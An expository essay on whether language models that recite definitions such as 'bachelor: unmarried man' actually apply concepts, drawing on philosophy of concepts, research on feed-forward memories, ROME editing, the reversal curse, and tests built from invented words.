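# Whether a language model that stores word definitions interprets concepts

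## Definitions, concepts and what a language model computes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. If a user asks what a bachelor is, the model will answer that a bachelor is an unmarried man. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much this correct answer proves. The model may have only a stored association, a link in its internal settings from the word to the words of its definition. Or it may interpret a concept, which means treating "bachelor" as standing for a condition that some people meet and others don't, and applying that condition wherever it matters, for example to a man on the morning after his wedding or to a suspect in a crime novel whose wife turns out to be alive.

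The meaning of "concept" is contested. In the loosest useful sense, a concept is whatever lets a system sort cases, draw inferences and use a word in a unified way. This definition leaves open whether any language model has concepts.

### Three systems with the same answer

Imagine a printed dictionary, a lookup program and a competent speaker of English, all of which give "an unmarried man" for "bachelor".

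A dictionary holds the definition of "bachelor" in print. Readers can do a great deal with it, but only because they already know what marriage is and what a man is. A lookup program does a little more. When someone types a word, it searches a table and prints the entry. This is retrieval, which means producing a definition, or the word it defines, from a stored association. But the program can't answer "Tom married Ana on Saturday; is Tom a bachelor?" unless a programmer put that exact question into the table.

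The speaker does not need such an entry. She can sort people she has never heard of into bachelors and others, and she can infer that if Tom is a bachelor, he has no wife. She can also notice errors, including her own. If she calls Tom a bachelor and then sees his wedding photographs, she takes it back without prompting.

One could try to close the gap by adding entries to the table. In a 1981 thought experiment, the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine now known as Blockhead that holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges. The machine would give the same answers as the speaker, but the two would differ in how they produce each answer and in what would have happened had the question or the facts been different. In his encyclopedia entry *Semantics, conceptual role*, Block (1998) includes in a thought's role both the effects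 it has and the effects it would have had in other circumstances.

Language models are not literally Blockheads. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) points out that models memorise some training text word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Sceptics grant that models handle cases close to their training examples, but still doubt that they reliably handle cases far from them. For "bachelor", a model might store one association for the definition and a set of separate habits for using the word, with nothing connecting them.

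In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), the philosopher Colin Allen proposed testing for concepts in animals by looking for animals that detect their own sorting mistakes. Researchers cannot ask animals for definitions, and an animal that reliably tells trees from other things might only be reacting to a stimulus. Allen argued that only an internal representation, separate from the perception of the moment, could explain the ability to detect such mistakes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a related criterion, that a genuine concept can be applied correctly or incorrectly by a standard other than what seems correct to its user. The lookup program can print a wrong entry, but only the people who read the entry judge it against a standard.

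One rarely needs all these tests with people. A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this assumption is reasonable. People could misunderstand a concept in very many ways, but only a limited number occur in practice, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them out. The same reasoning applies to a model only if its misunderstandings fall into the same patterns, and they may well not. The abstract of a talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), reports that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. This is a speaker's summary, without data or peer review, but if it is even roughly right, a correct definition from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from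 a pupil.

### What counts as having the concept BACHELOR

Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals to distinguish the concept BACHELOR from the English word "bachelor". They have several theories of what a concept is, which imply different standards for having one.

On the classical view, a concept is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes the definition as a set of conditions that are individually necessary (everything under the concept must meet each one) and jointly sufficient (whatever meets all of them falls under the concept). The stock example is BACHELOR, whose parts are UNMARRIED and MAN. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the view is attractive because it uses the same parts to explain how people learn a concept (by assembling the parts), how they classify a new case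 (by checking whether each part applies), and why the concept refers to the things it does.

The Encyclopedia of the Mind gives the classical position as the claim that a person has a concept only if she knows its definition. If knowing a definition meant storing the right words, the lookup program would meet this condition for BACHELOR. But on the classical account, sorting Tom as a bachelor or not requires checking him against UNMARRIED and MAN, so the system needs those two concepts as well. Composition is combining the parts of a definition into a single condition for deciding new cases, and neither the dictionary nor the lookup program does this. The best-known problem for the classical view is that satisfactory definitions are hard to find for most words. Even the definition of the stock example, "bachelor", varies. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, gives it as "unmarried eligible male human",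 which would exclude some men who fit "unmarried man".

On the prototype view, something falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties that typical members have. No single property has to be compulsory, so the concept doesn't need a strict definition. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch provided experimental evidence for this view in the 1970s. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and they are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit. A prototype for BACHELOR might include being an adult man, having no wife, living alone and being free to marry. A system would have the concept if it sorted people by their similarity to this prototype, classifying typical bachelors quickly and confidently, and being slower or less certain about a monk or a man who has lived with the same partner for twenty years.

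A researcher's view of concepts therefore affects how she marks a test. If a model hesitates to call the monk a bachelor, the hesitation is a mistake under the definition "unmarried man", but on the prototype view a system that had the concept would be expected to hesitate. Published studies adopt one view or the other, if only as a working definition. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) took theirs from prototype theory in *What are They Thinking?*, which looked for traces of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy inside several small models. *Potemkin Understanding* describes a concept as a set of rules. It counts the haiku as a concept but not the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, because a single fact does not generalise. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) likewise treats a concept as a compact rule that lets one recognise or produce many instances, so "opportunity cost"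 is a concept and "the Industrial Revolution" is not.

According to inferential-role theories, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* roughly describes them, to understand an expression is to be prepared to make certain inferences with it. Someone who has the concept VIXEN will infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and then "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". Someone who has the concept BACHELOR would infer "Tom is a bachelor" from "Tom is a man and has no spouse", "Tom has no wife" from "Tom is a bachelor", and "Tom is not a bachelor" from "Tom has a wife". On this view, a system has a concept if it makes inferences like these. The argument for the view compares a thinker with a thermostat. A device can respond differently to red things and still have no concept of red, because it does not infer that a red thing is coloured and is not blue.

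Supporters of the view that meaning is inferential role disagree over whether links to perception and action count too. On a strict version, only moves from sentence to sentence count, and a text-only system could in principle make these. A broader version also counts the step from seeing a wedding ring to saying "married", and Millière and Buckner note that Block's original formulation was of this broader kind. Two supporters of the view can therefore reach opposite verdicts about the same text-only model.

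### What a transformer computes

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, which is the same regardless of the surrounding text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens and 3,072 numbers in each list.

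The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 62 in MiniMax-M2, and each layer revises them. Abdelwahab and colleagues write eᵢ⁰ for the i-th token's starting list and eᵢˡ for its list after layer l. A model's activations at a given layer are the numbers it computes there while processing a text. By the later layers, the activations at "bachelor" can differ greatly between a sentence about university degrees and one about weddings.

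A layer has two main parts:

- Attention moves information between tokens. For each token the model computes a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, with more weight on the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner, attention can carry information about "class" to the position of "it".
- The feed-forward block then works on each token's list separately. In its plainest form it multiplies the list x by one grid of weights W₁, passes the result through a simple non-linear function g, and multiplies by a second grid W₂, so that the output is W₂g(W₁x). The small test models in *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) have units of this form.

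Architectural details differ between models. MiniMax-M2 has 256 alternative feed-forward units ("experts") in each layer and uses 8 of them for each token. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 48 layers and 320 such experts and alternates between two kinds of attention.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, written P(next token | all the tokens so far). If the text so far is "A bachelor is an unmarried", then "man" should get a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

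Training sets the weights. The developers run the model on existing text, compare its predictions with the tokens that come next, and adjust the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. MiniMax-M2 was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens this way. Developers usually then train the model further on example conversations and human rankings of answers, which turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests.

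After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the model computes new activations for every text. A definition the model learned in training must be somewhere in the weights, though not as a readable entry such as "bachelor: unmarried man". If a user defines an invented word in a prompt, that definition is only in the activations and has no effect on the next conversation.

The training objective does not settle whether a language model has concepts. Some people argue that a system trained to predict the next token can only predict tokens, and so cannot have concepts. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Predicting the next word of a dictionary entry requires little more than a stored association. Predicting the next word of a story in which a character lies about being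 a bachelor may require more, and the same training covers both. Researchers have to study the trained model to find out what its weights do.

### Storing, applying and referring

People who argue about whether models "know what words mean" often conflate three questions: whether the model stores a word's definition, whether it applies that definition to cases, and whether its words refer to anything in the world.

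A system can store a definition without applying it, as the lookup program does. Shea's account shows how this might happen even in a mind. A thinker can recall some information, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Other information is held as a readiness to infer, as when someone who thinks that x is a whale immediately thinks that x is a mammal. A model might have "bachelors are unmarried" only in the first form. It would then recite the sentence on request and still write a scene in which a bachelor has a wife. The opposite is common in people, many of whom can tell chairs from stools but could not define either.

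Shea points out that "picking out" things with a concept can mean referring to them or sorting them, and that a thinker can sort badly and still refer. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is still talking about arthritis, because the word's reference depends partly on doctors and on facts outside his head. The worry about a language model is the reverse, that it might sort well without referring to anything. A system that learns only from text might only ever connect words to other words, like someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary in that same language. One reply is that its words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the text.

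In people the three usually occur together, which may be why they are easy to confuse. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Lake and Murphy (2021) defend the view that a word is a pointer to a concept. The concept holds what the speaker knows, and perception and action connect it to actual things. When someone shouts a warning that includes the word "car", the word brings up what cars look like and where they drive, and the listener jumps back onto the pavement. A text-only model lacks this connection through perception and action, but it can still be tested on application. Someone convinced that such a model refers to no men and no marriages can still give it a page about Tom and Ana and check whether it gives the same answer when the question uses "bachelor" as when it uses "unmarried man".

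## How a language model stores and retrieves what a word means

When a user asks what a bachelor is, the model has to use its weights to get from the token "bachelor" to the words "unmarried man". Most researchers who have studied which weights matter, and how, tested facts about named things, such as which city the Space Needle is in, because a program can check the answers. A definition has the same form as these facts (a word, a relation, an answer). Models plausibly retrieve both in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

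A language model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each word. This list already captures part of the word's meaning, because words that people use in similar surroundings get similar lists. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, traces this back to Word2vec, a small network from 2013. Subtracting its list for "man" from its list for "king" and adding its list for "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen". On Grindrod's account, such systems capture a word's meaning through its nearness to other words. But nearness doesn't supply a definition, since "bachelor" is presumably near "husband" and "wedding", and that alone doesn't settle whether a bachelor has a wife. Researchers looked for something more like a dictionary entry in the feed-forward blocks.

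### Keys and values

Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each block as a memory. Their formula is the W₂g(W₁x) of the previous section, written out one unit at a time:

FF(x) = g(x·k₁)v₁ + g(x·k₂)v₂ + … + g(x·kₙ)vₙ

Here x is the token's current list of numbers. Each key kᵢ is a row of the first grid of weights, and each value vᵢ is a column of the second. To get x·kᵢ, the model multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results, so the number is large when x matches the pattern in the key. The function g turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result is a coefficient that sets how much of the value vᵢ the block adds to its output.

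A toy block with three memories can show how a word calls up a defining phrase. Let x have only three numbers. The first is 1 if the text contains the headword "bachelor", the second is 1 if it contains the headword "spinster", and the third is 1 if the last word is "unmarried". Otherwise they are 0. Each value gives scores to the next words "unmarried", "man" and "woman", in that order. (In a real model the value is a longer list, which the model converts to word scores at the end.)

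| Memory | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, −2) | (3, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |

Suppose the text is "bachelor:", as in a dictionary. Then x = (1, 0, 0), and its products with the three keys are 2, 1 and −1. The function g turns the −1 into 0. The output is 2 × (3, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 2, 0) = (6, 2, 0), so "unmarried" gets the highest score, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of about 98%. The program adds that word and runs the block again, now with x = (1, 0, 1). The products are 0, 2 and 0, the output is (0, 4, 0), and "man" gets a probability of about 96%. The same three memories complete "spinster:" with "unmarried woman", but they are of no use for a story about Tom and his wedding.

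The memories in a real model are much less tidy. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model that had 4,096 memories in each layer and that Baevski and Auli had trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 training texts that produced the largest coefficients, then asked graduate students to look for patterns in those texts. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often concerned a topic, such as television shows.

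The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a value favoured most was the word that followed the key's best example in up to 3.5% of memories. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most memories unexplained, and in layers 1 to 10 the rate was close to zero. A typical text also activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top word was not the top word of any memory in it. A real model is therefore unlikely to hold the definition of "bachelor" in a single memory.

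Researchers still read the blocks this way. The 2025 paper *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* starts from the same formula, though it describes knowledge retrieval as only "one interpretation" of what the block does. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to split a model's activations into readable features.)

### From a name to an answer

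The same word can call for different answers. "Bachelor" should lead to "unmarried man" after one question and to "noun" after another, so a model needs some way to pick. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which it completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which should lead to "Apple". They switched off parts of the computation and measured the damage, and found that recall mostly went in three steps:

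1. The early feed-forward blocks add information at the last token of the name. The researchers converted the activations there into words and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share climbed to nearly 50% in the later layers. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In GPT-2, removing the early feed-forward updates cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30%.
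2. Attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt. When the researchers blocked this route, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%.
3. Attention then draws the answer from the name to the last token. Blocking this route in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the right answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's contribution, against 31.3% for the feed-forward blocks.

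The third step involves selection. Just before it, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words at the name's position, so attention did not simply copy the top-ranked word.

If definitions work this way, "unmarried", "man", "degree" and "party" might all become available at the token "bachelor". In these models a token draws only on the text before it, so this would happen before the model reached a later question. The lookup program fetches an entry only on request, whereas a transformer would have "unmarried" available every time "bachelor" appeared, including in a story where somebody asks about Tom's wife.

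Converting activations into words is only an approximation, and a poor one in the early layers. Attention units, as well as feed-forward blocks, can store facts. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted an answer in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention unit already paired the subject with the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-type models, but found that models based on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rely more on attention. Grindrod says it is still an open question what each part of a layer does.

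### Locating a fact and rewriting it

If particular weights hold an association, it should be possible to find those weights and change the association. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to do both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

The researchers used causal tracing to find the weights. This method runs the model three times on a text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the starting lists of numbers for "Space Needle", and the model will probably get the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information about the answer.

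Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring a feed-forward contribution at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring an attention contribution recovered at most 1.6. This fits the idea that the middle feed-forward blocks look up the subject.

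To change a fact, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the second grid of weights in one block, W, as a table of keys and values. A "key" here is the block's whole list of coefficients for a subject, where Geva's key was a single row of the first grid. To attach a new value v* to the key k*, ROME replaces W with Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

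The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the output the researchers want and the block's current output. C summarises keys from a sample of Wikipedia text and helps keep the change from disturbing other memories.

The toy block is simple enough to edit by hand if we leave C out. Suppose someone wants "bachelor" to mean "unmarried woman". After "bachelor: unmarried", the coefficients are (0, 2, 0) and the output is (0, 4, 0), but the output should be (0, 0, 4). The formula changes only the second memory's value, from (0, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 2). The block now defines a bachelor as an unmarried woman and still defines "spinster" as it did before.

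ROME did well on real models by the standards of the time. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Ordinary further training on the new fact scored 87.9% on rephrased prompts and only 40.4% on similar subjects.

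Some edits also affect what the model writes about things the edit did not mention. After Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, although the inserted sentence had not mentioned a vaccine. This is only one generated example, but it is hard to explain if the edit merely swapped one string of words for another. *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, course notes on the website of the Bau Lab, which is run by one of Meng's coauthors, takes the strong view that factual knowledge has "a discernible address inside the network".

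### What an edit changes

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether tracing finds where a fact is stored. If it does, an edit should work best at the location tracing identifies. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing on average across many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

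They found that edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked at nearly every layer, even for facts that tracing had located in other layers.

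They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact, some of them happen to do so, and a strong enough edit in one layer overrides what the others contribute. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, because it shows where information passes while the model is running, and where best to intervene is a separate question. They also warn that the result may not hold for models larger than GPT-J. But if they are right, a successful edit to the definition of "bachelor" would not show that the old definition had been stored in the edited weights.

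In 2022 Dai and colleagues claimed that a fact could be traced to between two and five "knowledge neurons", single units in the feed-forward blocks. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. The search found one unit for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Suppressing the plural unit made plural words less likely, but also "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns though grammar doesn't require one ("scattered rioting"). So the unit seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule about grammatical number. Suppressing these units changed at most 5.2% of the model's final choices.

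Niu and colleagues' tests of ROME bear more directly on word meaning. They used it to edit GPT-2 so that the model completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain", the edited model still recommended a dentist. In another edit, they changed the capital of Canada to Rome. When the city came first in the sentence, the model still described Rome as the capital of Italy and Ottawa as the capital of Canada. Across their datasets, for both GPT-2 and the newer Llama 2, edits worked on the edited statement in at least 96% of cases but did much worse with synonyms and reversals. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

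The toothache case is close to what one would expect of a stored association, because the edit affected only one of the two expressions "toothache" and "tooth pain". A person who came to believe that lawyers treat toothache would also believe that they treat tooth pain, because she understands both expressions to mean the same complaint.

Edits also tend to leave the consequences of a fact unchanged. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that should follow from changing one fact, and a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. Prominent editing methods often failed it. Niu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Yao and colleagues, who changed the university of the software engineer Watts Humphrey from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then have placed his studies in Boston, not Dublin.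 Editing methods succeeded on about 90% of rephrased statements but only about 50% of consequences like this one. Most of what matters about a definition is its consequences. For example, redefining "bachelor" as "unmarried woman" also changes whether Tom can be a bachelor.

It is less clear how much this reveals about definitions a model learned in ordinary training. Editing changes a few weights after training, whereas training adjusts all of them, using many texts that state a fact and many others that rely on it. Models can also connect facts they learned in training. Grindrod describes 2025 work by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who traced how a model completed "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Features for capitals and states became active, then one for Texas, which raised the probability of "Austin". The model retrieved the fact that Dallas is in Texas, though it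 was only asked for the capital, and that fact helped produce the answer.

The failed edits show that the words of an answer can change while much of the related behaviour stays the same. Researchers have not closed this gap, and a June 2026 paper, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, is still about how to make edits spread properly. The failed edits are not enough to infer how a model normally stores meaning.

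### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

A definition should hold in both directions. If being an unmarried man is necessary and sufficient for being a bachelor, then every bachelor is an unmarried man and every unmarried man is a bachelor. Someone who learns the first of these facts from a dictionary can normally infer the second.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models do the same with what they learn in training. They invented celebrities, so that no earlier text could help, and trained models further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each group contained 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. In one group the name always came first, and in another the description did. A third group had facts that appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to pick up the pattern.

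The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, gave these results when the researchers asked new questions about the facts:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

Given the description of Barrington, the models assigned her name no more probability than a random name from the same training set. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama-1 showed the same pattern, and more training data did not help. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Llama-1 models on instructions to give a specific answer to a specific question. The models scored above 80% when the instruction mentioned the question first and below 7% when it mentioned the answer first.

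Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. For instance, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named, GPT-4 succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they gave it ten tries at each question and needed only one correct answer. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have later trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such later training, showed the same imbalance.

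When "A is B" was in the prompt, the models could easily infer "B is A", so they could handle the logic. They could use a sentence in either direction when it was in their activations, but not when it had appeared only in their training data.

The toy block suggests why. If the input is "unmarried man:", x is (0, 0, 0) because neither headword is present and the last word is "man", so every coefficient is zero. The values also contain no score for "bachelor". To get from the definition to the word, the block would need another memory, with a key that matches "unmarried man" and a value that raises the score for "bachelor". Meng and colleagues had noticed the same thing in their edits. Changing a fact about the Space Needle did not change the reverse statement, and changing both took two edits.

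Training a model to predict the next token could produce this asymmetry. In a sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington", the model has to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation by comparing models with different training objectives. GLM, which learned to fill in gaps in a text, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. BICO, a training method designed to avoid the problem, raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

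Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even a very large collection of text won't contain every fact in both orders, because writers mention a few things constantly and most things very rarely. They propose training on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" would also appear as "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. In effect, though, this method teaches the second direction separately rather than making the model infer one direction from the other.

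A model has probably been trained on many examples of a common word and its definition in both orders, from dictionaries, crosswords and ordinary prose. If it can go from "bachelor" to "unmarried man" and back, it may be using a single condition or two stored associations that happen to agree. Rare words are more informative, as are words that a researcher has invented and taught in only one order. Reverse-dictionary tests measure whether a model can produce a word from its definition, which is the direction that a dictionary leaves out.

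The numbers above come from GPT-3, Llama-1 and GPT-4, and should not be taken to describe models in late 2026. A model that writes out intermediate steps could get around the problem in a way that GPT-3 did not use here. It could list people who might be Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, recall each person's mother, and recognise the match once it had written the sentence out. This would improve what the model can do, but the stored association could still run in only one direction.

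### What a stored definition is worth

Any system that uses a concept has to store something, so finding stored associations in a model is not evidence that it has no concepts. A human speaker also stores what she knows about bachelors somewhere in her brain, presumably in connections between cells, and some of those connections work better in one direction. For example, people learning a foreign language often recognise a word they could not have produced.

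But the lookup program stores a definition too, and finding the weights that lead from "bachelor" to "unmarried man" would explain only how a model recites it. The evidence about recall gives one reason to expect more from a transformer than from a lookup table, because associations may become active as the model processes a word, before it reaches any question about the word's meaning. The edits that changed "toothache" but not "tooth pain" are a reason to expect less. To find out which is right for a particular word, a researcher has to test the model on cases it can decide by applying the definition but not by reciting the stored phrase.

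## Definitions with necessary and sufficient conditions as a test

To find out whether a model applies a concept, a researcher needs cases with a known right answer. A definition that gives necessary and sufficient conditions provides them, because it settles every case in advance. Its logical form is

x falls under C if and only if x meets A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ

where C is the concept and A₁ to Aₙ are the conditions. Logicians call this a biconditional, because it joins two claims. The "if" half makes the conditions jointly sufficient, and the "only if" half makes each of them necessary. "Bachelors are unmarried" covers only part of the second half, and would leave someone unsure whether an unmarried woman is a bachelor.

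A system that applies such a definition should be able to do four things:

- accept every case that meets all the conditions
- reject every near miss, which is a case that meets all the conditions but one
- infer each condition from the word
- infer the word from all the conditions together

The first two abilities concern cases, and the other two concern sentences. Some philosophers identify concepts with abilities of roughly these kinds. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the concept CAT might be the ability to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. The reversal curse shows that a model can learn a link in only one direction, so the two inferences need separate questions.

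### An invented word with three conditions

Suppose "brask" means a box that is wooden, locked and empty. Any box either meets or fails each condition, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of box. One kind is a brask. Three are near misses that meet two conditions (a wooden, locked box with coins in it, for example), three meet one, and one meets none.

A model that answers "no" to everything gets seven of the eight kinds right, or 87.5%, without using the definition. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of brasks that the model accepts and the share of other boxes that it rejects. Always answering "no" gives 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so the balanced score is 50%.

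Other shortcuts score higher. A model that outputs "yes" whenever a box meets at least one condition accepts the brask but rejects only one of the seven other kinds, so it scores (100% + 14.3%) / 2, or about 57%. The table compares five rules. Its last column leaves out the easy cases and uses only the brask and the three near misses.

| Rule for answering "yes" | Plain accuracy, all 8 kinds | Balanced accuracy, all 8 kinds | Balanced accuracy, brask and near misses |
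|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 87.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Any condition holds | 25% | 57% | 50% |
| At least two hold | 62.5% | 79% | 50% |
| Wooden and locked (ignores "empty") | 87.5% | 93% | 83% |
| All three hold | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plain accuracy is the same for a model that always answers "no" and one that applies only two of the three conditions. Balanced accuracy separates them, but it is still too high for the "at least two" rule, which gets every near miss wrong. When the test includes only the brask and the near misses, that rule's balanced accuracy is no higher than that of always answering "no".

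The problem gets worse as definitions get longer. Ten conditions give 1,024 kinds of case, of which only ten are near misses, so a random sample would contain hardly any. A model that ignored one of the ten conditions would still have a balanced accuracy of about 99.95% over all the kinds. A researcher therefore has to write at least one near miss for each condition and report errors by condition. She can also give credit for a word only if the model gets all its cases right. Someone guessing by coin toss would get the brask and its three near misses all right only one time in 16.

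The wording of the descriptions can also reveal the answers. If every near miss contains "not" ("wooden and locked but not empty") and no brask does, a model can score 100% by rejecting every description that contains "not". A better test would describe the near miss as "a locked oak chest with three coins in it" and the brask as "a locked pine crate with nothing inside". The model then has to work out that pine is wood, and it can no longer find the near misses by looking for a negative word.

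Questions about inference can also go beyond the four basic abilities. For example, if a box is wooden and locked but isn't a brask, there must be something in it, but we can't infer that a box isn't wooden from knowing only that it isn't a brask. A model that had merely linked "brask" with "wooden", "locked" and "empty" might well get the second inference wrong.

### Telling correct definitions from altered ones

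Another test is to keep the word fixed, alter its definition, and ask the model whether the definition is right. This is easy to do for thousands of words because nobody has to write cases. It tests application less directly, since the model judges a definition instead of deciding whether the word applies to a particular case.

Wang tried this with 713 adjective-noun compounds, such as "bad debt", in *Do Language Models Know What Words Mean?*, a Brown University paper. These are a reasonable choice because a bad debt isn't simply a debt that is bad, so a model can't get the meaning by combining the meanings of the two words. Wang tested four models, from GPT-2 (117 million weights) to LLaMA-3-8B (8 billion), with three kinds of prompt. The first paired the compound with its true definition, the second put "not" before the definition, and the third gave the true definition to the wrong compound,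 the one whose list of numbers in another model, BERT, was closest to the original's. Wang then compared the probability of words such as "true" and "yes" with the probability of words such as "false" and "no".

| Model | True definition accepted | Negated definition rejected | Neighbour's definition rejected | Balanced accuracy, true against neighbour's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.2% | 97.6% | 92.5% | 51.4% |
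| Falcon-RW-1B | 64.2% | 53.7% | 42.1% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 91.6% | 45.0% | 17.2% | 54.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 65.2% | 69.4% | 47.8% | 56.5% |

The last column isn't in Wang's paper but is calculated from the other figures. GPT-2 seems good at rejecting wrong definitions only because it rejects nearly everything, while Gemma accepts nearly everything. After averaging to correct for these biases, all four models score close to chance, and they all do worse with the neighbour's definition than with the negated one.

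Wang also put two worked examples in the prompt, a true statement about tractors followed by a false one about kiwis. LLaMA's score for rejecting the neighbour's definition rose to 61.4%, and its balanced accuracy to about 65%. GPT-2 and Gemma switched to accepting almost everything. Wang attributes this to the models copying the last label they saw, but that label was "False", so the explanation can't be right as it stands.

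The models are small and old. The nearest compound may also be so near that the definition fits it, in which case "yes" is the correct answer. Wang describes no check for this. The near misses for "brask" don't have this problem, because each one fails a stated condition.

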